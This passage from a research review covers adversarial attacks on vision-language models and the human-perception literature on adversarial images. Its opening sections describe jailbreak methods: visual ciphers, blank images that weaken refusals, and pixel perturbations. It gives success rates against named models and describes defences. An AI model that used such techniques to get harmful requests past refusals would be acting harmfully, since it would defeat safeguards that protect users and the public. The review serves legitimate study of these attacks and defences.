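Newer commercial models also have this weakness. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, summarises a 2026 paper on "visual ciphers", which convey a harmful request through harmless-looking pictures and neutral text. With five tries per request, the attack succeeded up to 97.5% of the time on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 40.9% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. A text cipher succeeded on 10.7% of requests to the Claude model, so moving the cipher into images made it about four times as effective. The attack works only if the model interprets the pictures correctly.

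### Even a blank image can weaken refusals

Even an image that conveys nothing can weaken a model's refusals. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 on 1,110 harmful requests that it could answer without looking at a picture. The smaller version of the model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests as text alone, and to 61.5% when each came with a harmless photograph. With a blank image in place of the photographs, the rate was still 56.9%. A blank image contains nothing to misperceive, so a more human-like encoder would have no error to correct.

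Liu and colleagues attribute the change to how developers build VLMs. The language model learns to refuse from text, and an image moves its internal state into a region where that training applies less well. They tested this by measuring the average-case effect of a meaningless image and subtracting it:

$$h^* = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $h_{\text{image}}$, $h_{\text{text}}$ and $h_{\text{blank}}$ are the model's internal states at the last token of the input when the request comes with its picture, with no picture, and with a meaningless picture. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With a correction calculated separately for each request and no change to the encoder, unsafe answers fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, while the model's score on a set of science questions fell only from 68% to 66%.

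Newer research shows that images do not always make models more compliant. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones to 17 open VLMs. They tested five of the models with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings. From the share of harmful requests refused, $H$, and the share of harmless ones refused, $F$, they calculated two quantities:

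$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A high $d'$ means that the model distinguishes well between harmful and harmless requests. A low $c$ means that it refuses readily, whatever the request.

Adding a blank image clearly changed $c$ in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and more permissive in seven. An ordinary photograph had almost the same effect (the correlation across settings was 0.97), while neutral text of the same length mostly did not.

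The blank image had opposite effects on two versions of LLaVA-1.5. It cut refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3% in the version without special safety training, but raised them from 87.2% to 95.4% in the version whose training included VLGuard, a set of image-and-text safety examples. LLaVA's training leaves the encoder frozen, so the difference must come from what the rest of the model learned.

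Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the image has its effect. These models process their input from left to right, so an image placed after the request cannot change how the model represents the request. With this order, refusal rates still changed in most settings. In MiMo-VL, one of the permissive models, the blank image lowered refusals of harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%. When the researchers prevented the answer and any input after the image from drawing on it, refusals rose to 96.0%. So the image seems to act on the final decision to refuse or answer.

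In every setting, $d'$ for text alone was larger than the change in $c$ from the blank image, so what the request asks for still affects refusal more than whether a picture comes with it. The paper therefore goes a little too far in presenting its results as refuting an earlier conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the text and not the image.

Pictures that do show something harmful can also fail to trigger a refusal. In six models that *V-DEAL* (2026) tested on video, harmful footage with a harmless question usually produced a weaker internal refusal signal than a harmful question in text. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in two models when requests asked them to locate something harmful in an image. The models' internal representations of these requests were closer to those of harmless requests than the representations of matching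 harmful questions were. Safety fine-tuning moved them closer to the region associated with refusal.

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) traces three VLMs as they refuse to answer and finds that the image influences their output throughout. It attributes the differences between the models to how each connects visual information to its safety decisions, rather than to how much of it the model takes in.

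### How much of the risk is pixel-level?

There appears to be no public estimate of what share of image-based jailbreaks is pixel-level. Developers do include images in their safety tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship model, Sol, responded safely to between 97.5% and 99.9% of disallowed requests that combined text and an image, depending on the category of harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra generally did better than Sol on the same tests.

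These scores do not separate altered pixels from visible content. OpenAI also forecast how often Sol would produce disallowed content in everyday use, but left out conversations with images or other media.

Weng and colleagues' results can't supply the share either, because they measured how often attacks succeed, not how often people try them.

Visible content is probably the larger problem for closed commercial models, because attackers don't have the weights, altered images transfer unevenly between models, and rendering text in an image requires no optimisation. For open models, attackers can calculate the perturbation directly, but someone running their own copy could also remove its refusals by fine-tuning. Pixel-level jailbreaks probably matter most when a company offers a service based on an open model or a publicly available encoder, because the attacker can prepare the image on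 a copy but cannot alter the company's model.

### What closing one route would be worth

Proponents of human-aligned encoders can accept most of this and still want to block pixel-level attacks. A moderator or a text-reading filter has some chance of catching a harmful request written in an image, but a human moderator would not notice a perturbation of 4/255. Qi and Henderson's experiments also showed that a single altered image can work for many different requests.

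Other defences already specialise by type of attack. Weng and colleagues tested CIDER, which removes noise from an image and checks whether this changes the image's relation to the request. It cut the success rate of attacks using perturbations of up to 16/255 from 36.5% to 4.3%. AdaShield, which adds a warning to the prompt, cut the success rate of attacks using text rendered in images from 25.1% to 0.9%. A developer could use both. However, the attacks were not adapted to these defences, and CIDER lowered LLaVA-1.5's score for general visual ability from 0.31 to 0.19.

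Better perception might also help with visible content, since a model can't refuse something it doesn't recognise. But it must also have learned to refuse what it recognises. When Weng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 on VLGuard, the success rate of every attack they tried, visible or pixel-level, fell to zero. On Qwen-VL, the same training only reduced the success rate of rendered text from 42% to 33%. They did not optimise the perturbations in these tests using the fine-tuned models' weights, so an attacker with access to those weights might still succeed.

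Croce and colleagues provide the best evidence that a more stable encoder can help recognise harmful images. They built a simple pornography detector that gives each new image the label of the most similar one among 1,500 labelled examples. They tested it on pornographic images before and after an attacker added perturbations of up to 8/255. The attacker knew the encoder but not the labelled examples. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the detector flagged 91.6% of the unaltered images but only 4.2% of the altered ones. With an adversarially trained CLIP, it flagged 92.2% and 75.0%. With DreamSim, which was tuned on human judgements without adversarial training, it flagged 95.6% and 5.4%.

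## Are people fooled by adversarial images too?

The case for human-aligned encoders assumes that people see the same thing in an altered photograph as in the original. For most adversarial images, anyone who looks for a few seconds does. People who get only a glimpse are more likely to be fooled, and some perturbations from adversarially trained networks change what people see even when they have time to look.

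### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer, so Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten image classifiers at once and tried the resulting images on people. A perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to transfer to another system. They also put a simulated retina in front of each network. It blurred the image more towards its edges, much as human eyes blur whatever is away from the centre of gaze, so the perturbation couldn't depend on detail that people would miss.

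The photographs came in three groups: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The researchers perturbed each photograph so that the networks would give the other answer in its group, such as "dog" for a cat. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 levels out of 255. People can see a change that large on a screen, but with time to look they generally still recognise the cat.

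Thirty-eight people took part. On each trial, a photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and ten high-contrast random patterns then masked it. The person pressed one of two buttons to say what the photograph showed.

Any noise makes a glimpsed picture harder to recognise, so a drop in accuracy alone would not show that people respond to the perturbation as networks do. In one of the experiment's two controls for this, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the same noise but stopped it lining up with the picture. The flipped perturbation changed the answers of two other test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the original attacks succeeded against them 57% to 89% of the time.

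In the other control, people could choose only between wrong answers. They might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" by up to 40 levels, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Noise that only made the picture harder to recognise would not make either answer more likely.

In all three groups, people chose the perturbation's target label more than half the time, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. When the right answer was available, they made more mistakes with the perturbation than with its flipped version. This difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Only 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs did worse with the real perturbation than with the flipped one.

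Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what seem to be the same data and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. So the perturbations push people in the same direction as networks, but far less strongly.

The perturbations were also large. Guo and colleagues calculate that changing every pixel value by 32 levels gives a perturbation of length 48.7 on the scale they used for their monkey experiment. They note that above a length of about 20, simply pasting in the other object can change what people see, without using a network. Still, some jailbreak studies allow changes of 64 levels.

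### What extra time does

In the visual cortex, signals travel forwards, but also backwards from later areas to earlier ones and sideways within an area. This feedback takes time, so little of it happens when an image is shown briefly and masked. The ten classifiers had no feedback, and CLIP has none either, since it passes an image through its layers once.

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why their images did not fool people with time to look. Feedback in the brain may make people fundamentally more robust. Or people with time to look may still be highly vulnerable, but to different images, because perturbations made on networks without feedback don't transfer to a brain that is using it.

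If the first explanation is right, developers could try to build similar feedback into an encoder. If the second is right, doing so would help little, because an attacker with the new encoder's weights could optimise the perturbation on it directly instead of relying on transfer from another model.

The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. When both answers were wrong, the perturbation significantly biased people's quick responses but not their slow ones. That fits the first explanation, though people may answer faster when a perturbation has affected them. More time also doesn't remove the effect entirely. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the perturbation, compared with 8.9% with the flipped one. They acknowledge that such a large perturbation may have hidden parts of the animal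 that people needed to see.

They also cite several studies in which networks with sideways or feedback connections were more robust, though such networks need the same adaptive testing as any other defence.

### A small bias that survives unlimited viewing

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbations as small as those in machine-learning research and set no time limit. People nearly always name the object correctly when perturbations are that small, so asking them what a picture shows reveals little. The researchers instead showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side until the person chose one. Both versions clearly showed the same object, so only the perturbations could lead people to favour one.

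In one experiment, people saw two versions of a photograph of, say, a cat, one that raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and one that lowered it, and picked the more cat-like version. They may have picked it just because it was sharper. In another experiment, the photograph showed something other than a cat, and people chose between a version perturbed towards "cat" and a version with the mirror image of that perturbation.

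The best-controlled experiment showed people two versions of the same image, each perturbed toward a different target, such as "cat" or "truck". In some blocks of trials, people were asked which version was more cat-like, and in others, which was more truck-like. Their answers about the same pair differed systematically depending on the question, which a general difference in image quality could not explain. The drawback is that the question can sound like nonsense, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

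Each of the three experiments had 389 to 396 participants and used perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. People agreed with the networks more often than chance in all three, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first and 5 to 7 in the others. The bias grew with the budget but was reliable even at two levels. At that budget, people in the cat-and-truck type of experiment chose in line with the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations. Chance was 50%, so the effect on the network was about 18 times as large.

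When people had to name the object in a single image, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The perturbation can sway people who are otherwise undecided, but it rarely changes what they think they are looking at. So the assumption that people see the same picture is sound for small perturbations, though people do respond faintly to the patterns that dominate the network's answer.

The researchers also compared perturbations from two kinds of network with nearly equal accuracy. One was a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of an image from small neighbourhoods, and the other used self-attention, which lets every patch exchange information with every other, as in LLaVA's CLIP encoder. In separate tests, people chose in the predicted direction 51.5% of the time with perturbations from the convolutional network and 52.5% with those from the attention-based network, a difference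 that could be due to chance.

But when 396 people compared the two kinds at 16 levels, they clearly tended to pick the attention-based image as more like the target. The attention-based network relied somewhat more on shape, and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. People also tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. There was only one network of each kind, so it is hard to be sure that shape is the reason. The comparison also shows only which network's adversarial images affect people more, not which network is harder to attack.

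### Guessing a network's answer

Other research seemed to show much closer agreement between people and networks. In most of the eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people guessed what label a network had given to an adversarial image. Many of the images were abstract patterns, such as a golden blob that a network had labelled "bagel", rather than altered photographs. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from 48 labels, about 90% of people agreed with the network more often than chance.

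Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found this last figure misleading. Those people beat chance, but chance meant agreeing with the network on one image in 48, and on average they agreed on only about 10% of the images. None of the 335 participants agreed on half of them. The same way of counting would classify about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network.

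They then made the alternatives harder. One image showed a fluorescent orange curve that a network had confidently labelled "volcano". Next to "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which suit an orange curve about as well. Over ten such images, agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, from 49.8% with random alternatives. Guessing would give 25%. It seems people had mostly been matching colours and simple forms to whatever labels were available.

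Images that fool many networks were no better at fooling people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When people chose between the networks' label and competitive alternatives, they agreed with the networks less often than chance. For generated images resembling television static, agreement was at chance. These results limit how far we can generalise from Elsayed and Veerabadran's experiments, because networks share some sensitivities that people don't have, and transfer between networks doesn't guarantee transfer to people.

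Zhou and Firestone did not claim that their result covers every kind of adversarial image. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda with faint noise added. Images like this are the closest to jailbreaks that change an image only slightly. In their view, the failure to see the gibbon may reflect the limits of human eyesight more than how people recognise objects, since the noise can be too faint for the eye to detect or even for a monitor to display.

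If that were the whole explanation, developers could get some of the benefit by blurring images before the encoder receives them, though an attacker can take the blur into account. Elsayed and colleagues accounted for their simulated retina when they altered images, and the networks that received its output still misclassified them. Dujmović and colleagues reject the explanation because networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or pose, even though people still recognise the object easily.

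### Perturbations that change what people see

The studies above mainly used ordinary networks to make their images. Images made with adversarially trained networks affect people much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* by comparing four versions of one classifier, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at different budgets. They used each version to alter photographs of animals, then showed each image for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who chose among nine categories such as dog, bird and crab.

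The largest perturbations in their main analysis had a length of 30. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, that changes each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255. By the same measure, two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. People can still recognise what is in a photograph after random noise of length 30 is added.

Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from the best adversarially trained version, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. The method worked nearly as well on photographs from the internet and social media (55%).

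The effect stayed about the same whether people saw the image for 100 or 800 milliseconds. This somewhat supports Elsayed and colleagues' second explanation, in which people are vulnerable but images from ordinary networks fail to transfer to them. The evidence isn't decisive, because 800 milliseconds is still short and these images often contain visible parts of the new animal. A person who sees a dog in a picture with dog-like features may not have made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. To show that someone with unlimited time has been fooled, you need a standard for what the image really shows other than what people say.

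Smaller budgets can also change what people see, at least in tiny pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that kept 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255, the best result at the time. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 altered images that it had misclassified. Their accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions.

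Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the classifier. Assuming people would recognise every image the classifier got right, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. So a classifier that matched people exactly would not score 100% on this standard test.

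The sample is small, and the raters were the researchers themselves. The attack also targeted the classifier, so the 90% doesn't measure how people would do under an attack aimed at them. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same effect for attacks of at most 8/255 on a defence that combines several resolutions of an image. Successful attacks "not infrequently" affected people in similar ways. One made a house look like what people overwhelmingly called a road, and another made the sea look like mountains.

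This is partly good news for defenders, because a moderator has some chance of noticing an attack if the attacker can only move an encoder's embedding by adding something that people can see. But even the best classifier in Bartoldson and colleagues' figures was far from that robust. People could still recognise the original object in 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled it, or 72%.

### Do robust networks see like people?

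These results don't establish that adversarial training gives networks human-like vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagree. They used an image generator to search for pictures that one classifier would label a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a selection of the 1,008 images.

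The four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, while the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The classifiers' low agreement is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the design fixed their average at 50%. The two classifiers compared on each trial always gave opposite answers, so a person had to agree with exactly one of them. One of the four could still have been consistently closer to people than the others, but the experiment did not show this.

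The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative, because these classifiers played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust classifiers among them agreed better with people. Adversarial training controls how a classifier behaves close to ordinary photographs, and these images can be far from any photograph.

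Other recent work also finds both similarities and differences between people and networks. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) generated images on a network's boundary between two digits, such as 3 and 5, and collected 123,000 judgements of them from 246 people. People disagreed about many of these images, so some images are ambiguous to both networks and people. But *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) laid plainly visible geometric patterns over photographs and found that people classified the resulting images better than every model it compared. At the heaviest setting, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right.

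### Attacks on neurons in the monkey brain

The perturbations of length 1 that affected neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex were too small for people to notice. Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two images were identical, and for perturbations of that size they were right 51% of the time, which is about chance.

Primate vision may seem stable despite the errors of individual neurons because the brain corrects them. Guo and colleagues also raise the possibility that recognition is less robust than people assume, and that nobody has attacked it well enough to show it.

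Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, then attacked small groups of neurons, typically ten sites at a time in three macaques. They recorded the sites' responses to ordinary images on one day, fitted a network to those responses overnight, and showed the monkeys nearly imperceptibly altered images the next day. They wanted to push the group's activity in a chosen direction without disturbing it in any other, and the intended shift was about two and a half times as large as the unintended one.

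The method also worked in a rough imitation of natural viewing, in which the monkey saw eight parts of a scene one after another, for about 180 milliseconds each. By targeting different combinations of neurons, the researchers produced a pattern of activity that spelled "MIT".

So any error-correcting mechanism would have to do more than average over a few neurons or glances. But the experiment measured neurons rather than what the monkeys saw, and ten sites are a tiny fraction of this part of the brain. The network also predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed. The researchers had to prepare a separate perturbation for each part of the scene, and outside the laboratory an attacker would not know where the animal would look next. An attacker who submits an image to a VLM knows exactly which pixels the encoder will receive.

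### Which human should an encoder match?

An encoder could imitate a person's first impression of an image or their considered judgement, and these differ in how well they withstand perturbations. A standard encoder is more like a first impression because it processes the image in one pass. Training on brain recordings may increase that resemblance. Guo and colleagues, for example, showed each image for 100 milliseconds and counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared, which leaves out most of what happens when an animal keeps looking.

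It may also matter which part of the visual field the encoder imitates. A review, *Foveation* (2026), describes experiments in which Harrington and Deza compared images generated from adversarially trained networks with images from a model of how peripheral vision jumbles detail. People made the same type of recognition errors with both. If the resemblance is real, a robust encoder may be more like peripheral vision than like what people see when they look straight at something.

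Copying human vision would mean copying some of its weaknesses, but at small budgets these are minor. An encoder that followed a perturbation 52% of the time, as people did, would be much better than one that followed it 85% of the time. We can expect less stability from matching people as the budget grows. At 16/255, a perturbation of a 224 × 224 image can have a length of up to 24, not far below the 30 at which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo changed most people's answers. At such budgets, an encoder that agreed with people on every permitted image would have to change its embedding for some of them, though that need not produce a jailbreak.

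A more serious worry is that every attack on people has been designed on a neural network and then transferred to them. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo therefore treat their results as a lower limit on how easily small perturbations can change what people see. Much of people's apparent robustness may come from the lack of any white-box attack on their brains. A human-aligned encoder with public weights would not have that protection, however faithfully it reproduced human vision.

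## Do encoders fail because they use patterns people ignore?

Small perturbations to an image can reverse a network's answer while hardly affecting a person's. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these perturbations alter patterns that people don't use but that help networks classify ordinary photographs. If they are right, an encoder's weakness comes from the same training that makes it accurate, and a more human-like encoder would have to give up some useful information.

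### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the images. A feature might measure how furry something looks, or it might respond to a fine pattern that nobody would notice. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

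$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

The worst case is taken inside the expectation because the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image. A useful non-robust feature meets only the first condition. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its connection to the label.

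Standard training selects features only by how well they predict the label, so an imperceptible pattern counts as much as an animal's ears if both predict "cat" equally well. Surface texture may be one such pattern, though the definition doesn't depend on what the pattern looks like.

### Ten thousand weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which the features that give the best accuracy fail completely under attack. Suppose each input has 10,000 weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and mean $0.02y$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The sign of any single feature matches the label 50.8% of the time.

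Averaging them works much better, because the random parts mostly cancel. The average has mean $0.02y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its sign is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.02}{0.01}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let an attacker shift every feature by 0.04 against the label, which is a twenty-fifth of its standard deviation. The mean of the average becomes $-0.02y$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-2)$, or about 2.3%. In terms of the definitions, each weak feature has a usefulness of 0.02, and the attack turns this into −0.02.

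The single linear unit discussed earlier was also fragile because many tiny shifts added up. Its weights were arbitrary, but here ordinary training favors fragile weights because they help with the training task.

Suppose each input also has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. A shift of 0.04 cannot change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. A classifier that uses the weak features is more accurate on ordinary inputs, so training for accuracy alone tends to produce one that relies on them.

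Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this trade-off in their model of the data. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction $\delta$ of ordinary inputs, it classifies at most a fraction $19\delta$ of attacked inputs correctly. A classifier with 96% accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore has at most 76% accuracy under attack, and one with 99% has at most 19%. More training data would not help, because the trade-off comes from how the data are distributed.

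### Experiments with altered training images

The features in real photographs aren't labeled, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained classifiers to separate robust patterns from fragile ones. In one experiment, they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the patterns that an adversarially trained classifier uses. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the classifier's last internal layer responded almost as it did to the original, then gave the altered image the original's label. Patterns that the classifier ignores still came from the unrelated image, so they no longer predicted the label.

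Finally, they trained a new classifier on the rebuilt images using standard training and tested it on ordinary and attacked images. The larger of the two perturbations in the table would change each colour value by about 2.3 levels out of 255 if it were spread evenly.

| Training images | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under perturbations of length 0.25 | Under perturbations of length 0.5 |
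|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with a robust classifier | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with a standard classifier | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Removing fragile patterns from the training images made a new classifier much more robust, even though it was not trained on attacks. Rebuilding the images with a standard classifier had no such benefit, so rebuilding alone does not explain the gain.

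The gain does not hold up against stronger attacks, though. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks of up to 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The new classifier was 2.0% accurate under these attacks, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained classifier. They also found that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features.

In the other, better-known experiment in the 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each training image so that a standard classifier gave it a wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. An altered photograph of a bird might be labelled "cat", for example, so the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

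When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new classifier was right on 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter test, the wrong label depended on the true class, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". The new classifier was still right 43.7% of the time, whereas one that had learned from the visible content would have called ordinary birds cats and got almost everything wrong. On a simplified ImageNet with nine classes, the figures were 87.9% for random labels and 64.4% for labels that depended on the true class.

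So the perturbations must have contained information that applies to ordinary photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the experiment on five sets of medical images and again finds fragile patterns that predict the correct labels.

This would also explain why attacks transfer. Classifiers trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled images, and the kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

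### Some adversarial examples are bugs

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), one of several replies published in *Distill*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. Nakkiran optimised perturbations of up to 8/255 to fool one classifier without affecting ten similar ones. They fooled that classifier 98.6% of the time, but fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations fooled the newly trained classifier 52.1% of the time.

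Nakkiran then used these images in the fixed-label experiment. The new classifier learned from the visible content, giving ordinary images the shifted label 75.9% of the time and the correct label only 2.5% of the time. When the experiment used ordinary perturbations instead, the classifier was correct 23.7% of the time. So the usual attacks alter useful patterns, but networks also have weaknesses unrelated to those patterns.

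Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no fragile patterns to learn, which was to tell black squares from white ones. The pixels are slightly noisy, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands any perturbation of up to 0.9. But when he trained a network until it fitted nearly all of its 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, perturbations of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. The network was robust if he stopped training early.

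Other objections concern the definition of "non-robust features." Nakkiran points out that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all ordinary images, so every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), also by Goh, shows that adding a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one produces a feature that meets the definition. These objections to the definition are right, but the fixed-label experiment does not depend on it. If the perturbations had changed only useless patterns, the new classifier would have failed on ordinary images, as Nakkiran's did.

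The random-label version is weaker evidence because a perturbation can contain faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The 43.7% from the fixed-label version is more convincing because the robust features there point to the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse them.

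Ilyas and his colleagues accepted much of this. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they wrote that they had not meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from useful features, or that the dataset alone is to blame. They argued that fixing bugs will not be enough while models rely on fragile but useful patterns. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer and that a new classifier learns nothing from them, which supports the link between transfer and useful features.

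Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure how common each type is. They attacked one classifier and counted a perturbation as a bug if it barely changed the output of four others trained in the same way. Under weak attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly altered useful patterns. Adversarial training helped against both types. It protected well against bugs at small perturbation budgets, and attackers needed a budget of about 32/255 to alter the useful patterns enough to fool the classifier.

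The measure relies on identically trained networks sharing useful patterns but not bugs, which may not always be the case. Still, the result matters for human-aligned encoders because a white-box attacker with a small budget might find bugs even in an encoder that used none of the patterns people ignore.

### Do the patterns depend on how the network was trained?

The original experiments used classifiers trained on class labels, whereas CLIP learned to match images with captions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a classifier's fragile patterns are useful in other kinds of training. They made images that contained mainly those patterns and used them to train encoders by three methods that need no labels. The first, contrastive learning, brings together the embeddings of two versions of the same image. The second has the network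 fill in hidden patches, and the third has it remove noise. They then checked how well a simple classifier could read the class from each encoder's embeddings.

On CIFAR-10, contrastive training on the fragile patterns gave 43% of the accuracy that the same method reaches with ordinary images, while training on robust patterns gave 79%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 7% and 78%. When training on Tiny-ImageNet used class labels, the figure for fragile patterns was 65%. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts for one kind of training, not real features of the images.

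This does not mean that other encoders lack such a weakness. These fragile patterns came from a supervised classifier, and an encoder trained in another way may learn different ones. Attacks in the study transferred well between architectures but poorly between training methods, which fits this explanation. CLIP is certainly fragile, as the attacks on LLaVA showed, but its fragile patterns may not be the ones that Ilyas and colleagues found.

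Fragile patterns may also be hard to separate from the things people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes artefacts of a dataset from small patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with robust, meaningful features. An encoder could drop the artefacts without losing anything people care about, but dropping the entangled patterns might also make it worse at recognising features such as fur or feathers.

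### Features that share directions

A rival theory attributes the weakness to how networks store features, not to which features they use. If a layer's output has 1,000 numbers, it has room for 1,000 features whose directions are all at right angles. Networks seem to represent many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ (with length 1), then reading feature $j$ from the layer's output $\mathbf{h}$ gives

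$$\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, \mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features together, in a combination no photograph would produce, so that the interference adds up as the 10,000 small shifts did.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found this link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in very small networks, but made only cautious claims about how much it explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether each affects the other in networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. Nobody knows how to control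 superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so there they could test only the effect of adversarial training. Adversarially trained versions seemed to have less superposition, though the measurement was indirect.

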